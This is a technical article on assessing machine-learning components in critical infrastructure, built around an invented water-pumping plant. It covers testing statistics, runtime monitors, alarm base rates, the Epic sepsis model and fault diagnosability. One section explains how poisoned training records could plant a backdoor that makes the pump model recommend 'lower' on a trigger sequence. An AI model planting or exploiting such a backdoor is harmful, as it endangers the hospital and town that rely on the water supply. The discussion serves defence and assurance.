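# Evaluating machine-learning systems in critical functions: diagnosability, auditability, resilience to poisoning and graceful failure

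## What the four criteria mean and why test accuracy is not enough

Machine-learning systems now control, or advise the people who control, some of the equipment behind electricity, drinking water, transport and hospital care. Anyone who has to approve such a system needs to know how often it is right, and also what happens when it is wrong. Diagnosability is whether somebody would notice a mistake and find its cause. Graceful failure is whether the people and services that rely on the system would stay safe. Auditability is whether an outsider could check the operator's account of the mistake. Resilience to poisoning is how well the system withstands attackers who try to cause mistakes by tampering with the data from which it learns. Most of the vocabulary for these criteria comes from dependability engineering and computer security, and is older than modern machine learning.

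### Critical functions and learned components

A critical function is a service whose loss or corruption would seriously harm people or other services. CISA's *National Critical Functions*, a list that the US cybersecurity agency first published in 2019, has 55 entries, including the supply of clean water. To qualify, a function must be so vital that its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes an older definition from a 2001 Act, which covers "systems and assets" and their "incapacity or destruction". The newer wording fits machine learning better because a learned model that goes wrong usually keeps running. For example, a town may run out of water because its pumping station follows a model's bad advice, even though the station is intact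 and has power.

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as explicit rules. It may forecast demand, flag odd sensor readings, or recommend a setting to the operational technology, meaning the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. An engineer can read a handwritten rule and compare it with what the designers wanted, but a learned component has no such rule to read. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the training data as the component's specification, so a mistake in the data is a mistake in the specification.

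AI use varies across critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026) describes AI as becoming essential to running the US energy grid, transport and communications, with adoption moving faster than the safeguards. The American electric-power research institute EPRI (2026) offers control rooms a tool that ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. Water utilities are further behind. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on a survey of 100 people in the industry, puts the share of utilities using AI at scale at 2%.

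### An invented water plant

This and later examples use an invented plant that pumps treated water up to a tank, which supplies a town and its hospital. Every five minutes a learned model reads the tank level, the outflow, the time and the weather forecast, and recommends raising, holding or lowering the pump speed. It makes about 105,000 recommendations a year (12 × 24 × 365). A recommendation counts as harmful if following it would let the tank fall below the level the hospital needs or push the pressure in the mains beyond what the pipes can bear. Holding the speed when lowering it would have saved some electricity is a harmless mistake.

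A similar product is already on sale. *RLCore Unveils RLTune* (2026), a vendor announcement published by Water Online, describes a "continual learning" layer that works alongside a water plant's existing controls and keeps adjusting how the plant runs.

### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, terms often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the wrong service that the system's user receives.

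Suppose the plant's level sensor read 20 centimetres too high for one summer, and those readings went into the training records. The model learned that the tank lasts longer on hot evenings than it does. This false pattern is the fault, and it can lie dormant all winter. The first hot evening activates it, and the model's internal estimate of the remaining water is too high, which is the error. The error may have no effect, since a somewhat inaccurate estimate can still lead to the same recommendation. But if the error changes the recommendation to "lower" when the tank needs filling, the component has failed.

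The chain then repeats one level up. A failure of the model is an external fault to the pump controller, and if nothing there stops it, the plant delivers too little pressure and disrupts the hospital's water supply. That supply is a dependent function, one that needs the output of the system under evaluation in order to work. Dependence is a matter of degree, and a hospital with a day's water in its own tanks depends on the pump model much less than one without. A claim of "no failures" is also meaningless until someone specifies the boundary of the system. If an operator ignores the model's bad advice, the model has failed but the plant can still work perfectly.

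Avižienis and colleagues draw two further distinctions that matter for learned components. First, a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. This is probably the usual case when training data serves as the specification. Second, some faults are malicious. Their taxonomy already included trapdoors and logic bombs, which a developer or intruder plants during development to cause harm in use. Outside attacks usually need a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets them take effect, such as a training pipeline that accepts any sensor record without checking it.

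### The four criteria and the order in which they act

Resilience to poisoning comes first in the chain. Poisoning means corrupting a system's training data to change its behaviour, and resilience is the degree to which the system still behaves as intended. The plant can reduce the number of faults that get into the model by screening its records before training, or by training in a way that gives a small number of records little influence. Resilience to poisoning offers no general protection against accidental errors, such as those from the misreading sensor, although some of the same screening would catch them.

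Diagnosability is the degree to which people can detect faults already in a system and trace them to their source from what they can observe. An alarm on the hot evening shows that something is wrong, but not whether the sensor, the model, the network or the pump has failed, and each needs a different repair. The detector can also be wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

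Graceful failure limits the damage from whatever faults remain. Service declines in a bounded and visible way, and dependent functions stay safe. At the plant, this might mean that the pump reverts to a fixed daily schedule, an operator gets a message, and the hospital keeps its water pressure while the town pays for some wasted electricity. Switching everything off is the safe response for many machines, but here it would be disastrous because it would cut off the water. Avižienis and colleagues noted that safety and availability often conflict, but much of a water supply's safety depends on its being available.

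Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can check claims about a system using its records and access to the system. It does not prevent failures directly, but it is included because dependability was originally defined as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The operator may have good grounds for trust, but the hospital, the regulator and the public need a way to examine those grounds. An audit therefore covers the claims made under the other three criteria, including the claim that the training data were clean.

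The order is more logical than chronological, and a weakness early in it affects what comes later. For example, if a fallback depends on an alarm and the detector misses half of all failures, even an excellent fallback can help only in the other half. Official documents, including the 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology and the NIST profile for critical infrastructure, cover some of the same topics.

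### What a perfect test record can support

The National Academies found that machine-learning researchers usually evaluate systems only on task accuracy. At the plant's volume, a system that is 99.9% accurate still makes 105 wrong recommendations a year. The accuracy figure also doesn't show which way those recommendations were wrong, and an unneeded "raise" is rarely as bad as a mistaken "lower".

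The more interesting case is a test with no harmful recommendations at all. Suppose that each recommendation has the same probability *p* of being harmful, and that the recommendations are independent, so that one bad recommendation makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of *n* in a row without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

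(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After a year with no harmful recommendations at the plant, the ceiling on the rate of harmful recommendations is 3/105,120, or about 0.0000285. Multiplied by next year's 105,120 recommendations, that is three harmful ones. The *n* cancels, so after a clean period of any length, the ceiling for the next period of equal length is about three events. This is not a forecast, since the true rate might be zero, but the test cannot exclude a rate that high. After a clean run on a held-out test set of 10,000 cases, the ceiling is much higher, at about 32 harmful recommendations a year.

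| Claim about harmful recommendations | Failure-free years needed, 95% confidence | Failure-free years needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most three a year | 1 | 1.5 |
| At most one a year | 3 | 4.6 |
| At most one in ten years | 30 | 46 |
| At most one in a hundred years | 300 | 460 |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a program run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After one year without failure, the program has a 1/2 chance of surviving another year and a 1/11 chance of surviving ten more. For the median time to failure to be a billion hours, the observer would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation. Prior knowledge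 can reduce the observation time, but it has to be very strong, and a good track record does not provide enough. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, their formula gives it an 11/12 chance of succeeding in the eleventh.

A system that is good but imperfect needs even more testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the interval for an observed failure rate *p̂* in *n* test cases as *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*/*n*), with *z* about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the system's true failure rate is half the permitted rate *p*₀, narrowing the interval enough to tell the two apart takes about 7.7/*p*₀ cases. For a permitted rate of one harmful recommendation a year, that is nearly eight years of operation, compared with three for a system with a flawless record. Even then, the imperfect system would pass only about half the time, because its observed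 rate is as likely to land above the pass mark as below it.

A record of "no failures" means only that nobody noticed any. If the staff would recognise only half of the harmful recommendations, the ceiling after a year with no recorded failures doubles from three to six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related difficulty. Once a safety monitor has braked the car, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, and somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The same is true when an operator overrides the pump model. Even a simple failure count therefore depends on diagnosability and good records.

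Replaying ten years of stored data through the model in an afternoon would speed up testing and produce a large *n*, but the recorded tank levels resulted from decisions people made at the time. Only a simulation can supply the levels that the model's own advice would have produced, so the result is only as good as the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini also made representative test cases a condition of any such prediction, and it is hard to ensure that test cases represent the years ahead.

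### Changing conditions and attackers

The rule of three needs independent trials with a constant failure rate, and the plant's recommendations meet neither condition. The 288 recommendations made in a day share the same weather pattern, the same sensors and roughly the same level of demand. If the fault appears on some days and not on others, *n* for a year should be 365, the number of days. The ceiling is still three, but these are now three bad days, each with up to 288 chances to drain the tank.

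Salako and Muhammad call independence between successive decisions "only approximate, at best", and they modelled what happens when an assessor doubts it. As failure-free decisions accumulate, justified confidence first rises and then falls, eventually to zero, because a very long run without failures could also mean that benign conditions have persisted. This result is the worst case over all the prior beliefs that the assessor's evidence permits. An assessor with good reason to believe in independence can rely on the simple model for longer.

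An overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in particular situations. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating reliability situation by situation, objects to using one global failure probability for this reason. Suppose hot evenings with a burst main account for one recommendation in a thousand. A year without failures then contains about 105 such recommendations, so the ceiling on the failure rate in that situation is 3/105, or nearly 3%. If no main burst on a hot evening that year, the data set no ceiling. These are the hours when the hospital most needs the plant to work. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues more generally that AI built for uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggles with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions.

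Conditions also change after testing. Learning theory has mostly assumed a single, stationary distribution of inputs, and the National Academies say that the resulting algorithms break down when the distribution shifts, "as it inevitably does in real applications". A new housing estate or a replaced sensor is enough to shift it. Changes to the model matter too, and Salako and Muhammad restrict their bounds to the period between one significant software update, or change of environment, and the next. Statistical methods can carry some confidence across an update, under assumptions about the new version being an improvement. Without them, a plant that retrains its model every month never reaches an *n* above about 9,000, and for a model that learns continually it is hard to say what *n* would be.

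Attackers break the assumption in a more basic way because they choose the inputs. Someone could poison the training records so that the model recommends "lower" whenever the level sensor reports one particular sequence of values. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. The sequence practically never occurs by chance, so ten million ordinary trials would pass without a failure. Yet anyone who can feed in the sequence gets a harmful recommendation every time. The 3/*n* bound still holds for ordinary inputs but does not apply to this one. Such access is a realistic worry for water plants. WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026) summarises testimony to Congress in which the US government's audit office warned that connecting operational technology to internet-linked devices can expose critical systems to intrusion.

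Testing can therefore support a modest claim about the model, for stable conditions and inputs that nobody has tampered with. Any further assurance has to come from the safeguards around the model. If a separate check stopped 99 of every 100 harmful recommendations, three a year would become three a century, a rate that no feasible amount of testing could have shown for the model alone. This calculation holds only if the check does no worse on the model's failures than on other cases, and experience with software gives reason to doubt that. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs were hard for all of them. A check that reads the same faulty level sensor as the pump model would miss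 the model's error on the same hot evening.

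## Detecting that a learned component has gone wrong

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a learned component in operation and raises an alarm. Most monitors score each case and raise the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms.

The pump model has a hidden fault that makes a useful test case. It learned from a summer of level readings that were 20 centimetres too high. Technicians have since repaired the sensor, but on the next hot evening the model will still recommend "lower" when the tank needs filling.

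### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What goes in | What comes out | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility limits | Measurements and the recommendation | Pass or fail against fixed rules | Wrong values inside the limits |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The model's input, or internal values computed from it | A score for how unusual the input is | Mistakes on familiar inputs |
| Confidence estimate | The model's own output | A probability that the output is right | Confident mistakes |
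| Disagreement between models | One input, sent to several models | The spread of their answers | Mistakes that the models share |
| Drift test | A batch of recent inputs, outputs or errors | Whether the batch differs from a reference period | Isolated mistakes, and faults already present in the reference period |

Engineers write plausibility limits by hand. A rule that compares the change in the tank's level with the water pumped in minus the water drawn out could expose a stuck sensor. It would have missed the bad readings all summer, though, because a constant 20-centimetre offset cancels out of the change. A limit on pump speed would not have helped on the hot evening, because "lower" is ordinary advice. A rule that projects the tank's level forward from the measured outflow is more likely to catch the problem, since it does not depend on the training records.

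An out-of-distribution detector compares the input with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one for pictures taken from landing aircraft. It measures four properties of each picture, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the picture if any of them falls at the extremes of the training range. An equivalent detector at the plant would not raise an alarm on the hot evening, because the training records contain many hot evenings.

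Many detectors instead use features, the internal values that a model computes from its input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed that this can fail because a model learns only the distinctions its task requires. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the distance between features scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In larger models, keeping only the most informative features improved such detectors by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features differed between kinds of unusual image, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing which kind will appear. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different internal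 check, which discards a prediction if the features it should depend on are inactive.

Confidence estimates require almost no extra computation, since most classifiers already produce a probability for each option. The plant could send any recommendation with a confidence below 90% to an operator. Li and colleagues object that low confidence often means only that a familiar case is ambiguous, while the model can be very confident about an unfamiliar input. The pump model would probably be confident on the hot evening, because a whole summer of records showed the same wrong pattern.

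Engineers measure disagreement by comparing the outputs of several models or several samples from one model. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) samples eight possible actions from a robot controller at each step and measures their spread. But five pump models trained on the same false summer data would agree with each other and still be wrong. Li and colleagues also found that combining models did not fix the weakness of confidence-based detectors.

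Drift tests check for changes across many cases. Joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) gives the example of statistical process control, a factory method that flags values outside their normal variation. Suppose the pump model also forecasts the tank level an hour ahead, and its average daily error normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A control chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations would flag any day when the average error exceeded 6 centimetres. This could catch the hot-evening fault, though only after the tank level had begun to fall. A chart of the inputs alone would not show the fault.

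### Measuring a monitor

Most published tests, including those surveyed in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), start by counting four outcomes: faulty cases that raise an alarm (true positives, TP), faulty cases that don't (false negatives, FN), fault-free cases that raise an alarm (false positives, FP), and fault-free cases that don't (true negatives, TN).

Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

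False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Both change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*s*_faulty > *s*_sound) + ½ P(*s*_faulty = *s*_sound)

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection instead describes performance at one demanding threshold. The tester finds the highest threshold that detects at least 95% of faults and calculates FP / (FP + TN) there. The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose 90% of faulty recommendations score above every sound one, and the other 10% score no differently from sound ones. The AUROC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, which sounds excellent. But to catch 95% of the faults, the threshold has to drop to the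 median score of the sound recommendations, so half of them set off the alarm.

Detection delay is the average time from the start of a fault to its alarm:

Detection delay = (1 / TP) × Σ (*t*_alarm − *t*_fault), summed over the detected faults

Detection delay needs to be reported beside the detection rate, because a monitor that catches only the obvious faults can have a very short delay. At the plant, the delay should be compared with the time the tank takes to fall to the hospital's minimum. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching failures of AI agents, uses a related measure, which is how much of a run must pass before a detector's AUROC reaches 0.70. On one set of tasks, the strongest detector scored 0.813 after a quarter of the run and 0.819 at the end, so waiting barely improved its score. Another detector started at 0.364, worse than guessing, and never reached 0.70.

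Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error, the tester sorts *N* outputs into groups by stated confidence, with *n*_b outputs in group *b*:

Expected calibration error = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

If a model assigns 99% confidence to 800 of 1,000 recommendations and 97% of those are right, and assigns 80% to the other 200 and 80% of those are right, its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. A low calibration error does not make confidence useful as a monitor. If one pump recommendation in 1,000 is faulty, a model that assigns 99.9% confidence to every recommendation has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not help identify the faulty one.

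Engineers can often correct poor calibration with a small adjustment. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them into probabilities. The National Academies stress that calibration must hold for the data that arrive after deployment. Operators can keep adjusting it if the true outcomes are known quickly, as when a self-driving car predicts where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds.

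### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one pump recommendation in 1,000 is faulty, and that a monitor catches 95% of the faulty ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a year the counts are roughly these:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 | 1,050 | 1,150 |
| No alarm | 5 | 103,965 | 103,970 |
| Total | 105 | 105,015 | 105,120 |

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. The operators get three alarms a day, and a real one about twice a week. If π is the share of cases that are faulty (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

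share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Detecting more of the faults barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every fault, only 9% of its alarms would be real, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to almost half. Improving the pump model lowers the share, because fewer of its recommendations are faulty. If three recommendations a year were faulty, only about one alarm in 370 would be real, and a clean year of testing cannot rule out a fault rate lower than that.

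CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warn that mistaken alarms distract staff and can lead to further human error. Staff who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may also stop looking properly, and the monitor's 95% detection rate would then overstate how many faults the control room catches. One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row, which adds ten minutes of delay. This would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million if false alarms were independent, but successive readings at the plant are far from independent, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

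### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have faced this problem on a large scale. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The same measures apply to it, although it monitors patients rather than another model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, meaning a test of the finished product by people other than its developer. It covered about 28,000 patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63, against at least 0.76 in Epic's own information sheet. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, a detection rate of 33%, while raising alerts for 18% of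 all hospitalised patients. Clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded to every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in mortality. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes that were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

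The timing of its predictions also affects how accurate the model looks. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time clinicians already suspected it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools external tests covering 922,754 cases and puts the original model's AUROC at 0.65, close to the Michigan figure.

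The model's alert rate also drifted when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks. Three weeks after the first case it was 21%, and total alerts had risen by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A control chart would have picked up a change of this size, but the hospital at Michigan paused the alerts because nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. A drift test on alert counts can likewise show that something has changed without showing that the model has got worse.

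Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the old version's share. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its sepsis cases.

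The alert burden is still heavy. If alerts are counted individually rather than by patient, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

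### Do unusual inputs predict wrong outputs?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect wrong outputs, and that detecting unusual inputs is a poor substitute. A model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one, like the pump model on the hot evening.

To test the idea, researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flagged every unusual image and no others. They ran it on 54 combinations of image data and classifier. The unusual images showed unfamiliar objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. With unfamiliar objects, which the classifier cannot label correctly, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because those errors were on ordinary images. It did worse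 on the other two kinds, where it also flagged many images that the classifier had got right. The researchers also compared six real monitors, and ranking them by unusual inputs caught gave a different order from ranking them by errors caught.

Out-of-distribution detectors are likely to miss a larger share of errors in operation than in tests, because tests contain a higher proportion of unusual inputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every image of an unfamiliar object. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch 95% of its errors if half the images showed unfamiliar objects, but only 17% if one in a hundred did.

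Dario and colleagues, a team that includes Guérin, offer a partial defence: unusual inputs are one threat among several, and each needs its own monitor. They tested three on 2,212 synthetic images of airport runways, using a small model that located the runway wrongly in 20% of them. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the approach for which the designers had specified the system. The second was the image-property detector described above, and the third compared the model's features with those from its correct detections. Their results convert into these rates:

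| Monitor | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Unusual inputs | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the combination is only slightly better than chance. Only the model-behaviour monitor is clearly better than chance. These monitors were deliberately simple, but the result supports Guérin's objection, and the team considers current availability too low for safety-critical use. The operating-limits monitor's alarm is still useful when the model is right, because it means the aircraft is outside the specified conditions.

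The second experiment is more favourable to detecting unusual inputs. With mild random noise added, the model was wrong on 32% of images. The model-behaviour monitor caught about one in eight of these errors. Monitors that depend on a model's features can fail when a disturbance distorts those features too. The unusual-input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting practically every image, including the 68% that the model got right. Dario and colleagues find that acceptable because such corruption is rare. Their argument works for a brief sensor fault when a safe fallback is available, but much less well for fog that lasts a week.

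Guérin's alternative, counting the errors caught, needs examples with known answers, and nobody has a representative set for conditions that have never occurred. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) similarly argues that engineers can measure the false-alarm rate of a detector of out-of-scope use, but not its absolute detection rate. Explicit rules are an exception. If half of a driving component's out-of-scope use would happen outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of that, the check alone detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. Someone still has to estimate the one half, but others can at least dispute that estimate.

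### Is the alarm worth acting on?

A correct alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run at regular checkpoints, then restarted from those checkpoints many times, either letting the robot continue or making it perform a short recovery routine first. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 had a checkpoint from which continuing gave the robot a good chance of success. Adding the recovery routine as an option raised that number to 34. In some other conditions, the routine made success less likely.

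They also worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its only response is to stop the robot and start again. In simplified form, the break-even false-alarm rate is

*f** = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *d* × (saving per failure caught / cost per false alarm),

where *p* is the share of runs that fail. Stopping a doomed run early saves only some time, while stopping a good one costs a reset and another attempt. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure immediately could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. Conventional measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. On cost, none of the 15 comparisons showed a monitor to be better than never intervening.

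The same formula gives a more favorable result for the water plant. Its monitor produces about 10.5 false alarms for every fault caught, so it is worth using if catching a fault prevents more than 10.5 times the harm a false alarm causes. If an alarm takes an operator five minutes to check and a missed fault could leave the hospital short of water, the monitor is well worth using even though only 9% of its alarms are real, provided that the operator still checks them. If every alarm stopped the pump, the monitor could do more harm than it prevents.

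## Finding which component is at fault

After an alarm at the water plant, the next step is to find the faulty component. Whether that is possible depends on how many independent checks the plant has and what each one covers, and engineers can work it out before the plant runs.

### Units that test one another

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) sets out the basic model, which was intended for computers built from many processors. Each unit tests some of the others and reports 0 for healthy or 1 for faulty. A healthy tester is always right, while a faulty one may give either answer. The complete set of results is called the syndrome. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the syndrome identifies every faulty unit whenever at most *t* units are faulty.

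Their example is a ring of five units, each testing the next. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 reports 1, units 2, 3 and 4 report 0, and unit 1 may report either. This pattern identifies unit 1 as long as at most one unit is faulty. But if units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 1 may report 1 and unit 2 may report 0, and the same syndrome can occur when only unit 1 is faulty. The ring is therefore 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

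No arrangement of tests can guarantee to identify up to *t* faulty units among fewer than 2*t* + 1. If 2*t* units are split into halves, A and B, and every unit in A is faulty, the working units in B pass one another and fail those in A. The faulty units can give any answers, so they might pass one another and fail those in B. The same syndrome could appear if every unit in B were faulty instead, so it would not show which half to repair.

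One more unit is enough if every unit tests every other. At least *t* + 1 units are then healthy, and they all pass one another, so they form a loop in which each unit passes the next. If any unit in such a loop is healthy, its verdict on the next is right, so the next is healthy too, and so on round the loop. Any such loop is therefore entirely healthy or entirely faulty. A loop of *t* + 1 units can't be entirely faulty, so its members are healthy and their verdicts on the rest are reliable.

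Each unit also needs at least *t* testers. With fewer, all of its testers could be faulty at once, leaving no reliable verdict on it.

These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three instruments measure tank level and three others measure pressure in the mains, and each instrument is tested by the other two in its trio. This arrangement meets both conditions for two faults, because it has more than the required five units and each has two testers. Yet two faulty instruments in the same trio can pass each other and fail the healthy one. Hakimi and Amin supplied the missing condition in 1974, and *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) restates it. For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units must between them test more than *p* units outside the group. With *n* = 6, *t* = 2 and *p*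 = 1, any three instruments would have to test at least two others, but the instruments in each trio test none outside it.

Preparata and colleagues also defined a weaker property, sequential diagnosability, which requires the syndrome to identify at least one faulty unit rather than all of them. Technicians replace that unit and test again. For 14 units with up to six faults, their design needs only 24 tests, compared with at least 84 to find all the faults at once. Repeated testing and replacement suits a maintenance visit better than a controller that has to act every five minutes.

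### Three estimates of the tank level

Suppose the plant has three estimates of the water level in the tank. The level sensor from the earlier examples, a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, measures the depth directly. A flow balance starts from a known level, adds the water pumped in and subtracts the water drawn out. A learned estimator infers the level from the pump's power use and the pressure in the mains. The control system compares each pair of estimates and records a disagreement if the two differ by more than 10 centimetres.

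| What is wrong | Estimator and sensor | Estimator and balance | Sensor and balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | agree | agree | agree |
| Estimator | differ | differ | agree |
| Pressure sensor | differ | agree | differ |
| Flow balance | agree | differ | differ |
| Sensor and balance, by the same amount | differ | differ | agree |

With only the estimator and the sensor, the plant would have one column of this table, and a disagreement would show that at least one of them was wrong but not which. With the flow balance as a third estimate, a fault in any one of them produces its own pattern of disagreement. If the estimator was trained on the summer's bad readings, it puts the level at 2.6 metres on the hot evening while the repaired sensor and the flow balance both give 2.4, so the operator knows to distrust the estimator.

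The last row of the table is the same as the row for a faulty estimator. If each estimate is wrong in one reading out of 1,000, independently of the others, the sensor and the balance are both wrong in only one reading out of a million. A faulty estimator is then at least 1,000 times as likely as a simultaneous fault in the other two.

Now suppose the pressure sensor and the flow meters share a power supply. Its voltage drops when the pump is adding exactly as much water as the town is using, and the instruments freeze at their last readings. Both estimates then stay at 2.4 metres while the tank drains. The estimator runs on another circuit and correctly shows the level falling, so the comparison scheme identifies the only working component as faulty. If this happens in one reading out of 10,000, the scheme will be wrong about once in every 11 times that it identifies the estimator as faulty.

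ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) calls this a common cause failure, in which one event makes several elements fail. Its example is a pair of temperature sensors whose controller treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors fail in the same direction, the difference stays below 5 °C and the controller misses the fault. Adding a fourth estimate of the tank level would not restore the guarantee, because handling two faults requires five units. Giving the flow meters a separate supply would help more.

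With learned components, training data is another shared cause of error. If the plant retrains the estimator every month on the sensor's readings, a sensor that reads 20 centimetres too high gives the estimator the same error, and the flow balance then disagrees with both. Small metering errors also accumulate in a flow balance, so staff have to reset it occasionally. If they reset it from the faulty sensor, all three estimates agree on the wrong level.

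*Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (2017) assumes that all faults are permanent, which is a further limitation of the model here. A learned estimator can be right at noon and wrong at eight in the evening, so the three comparisons have to come from the same moment. Pooling a day's comparisons would mix results from when the estimator was working with results from when it was faulty.

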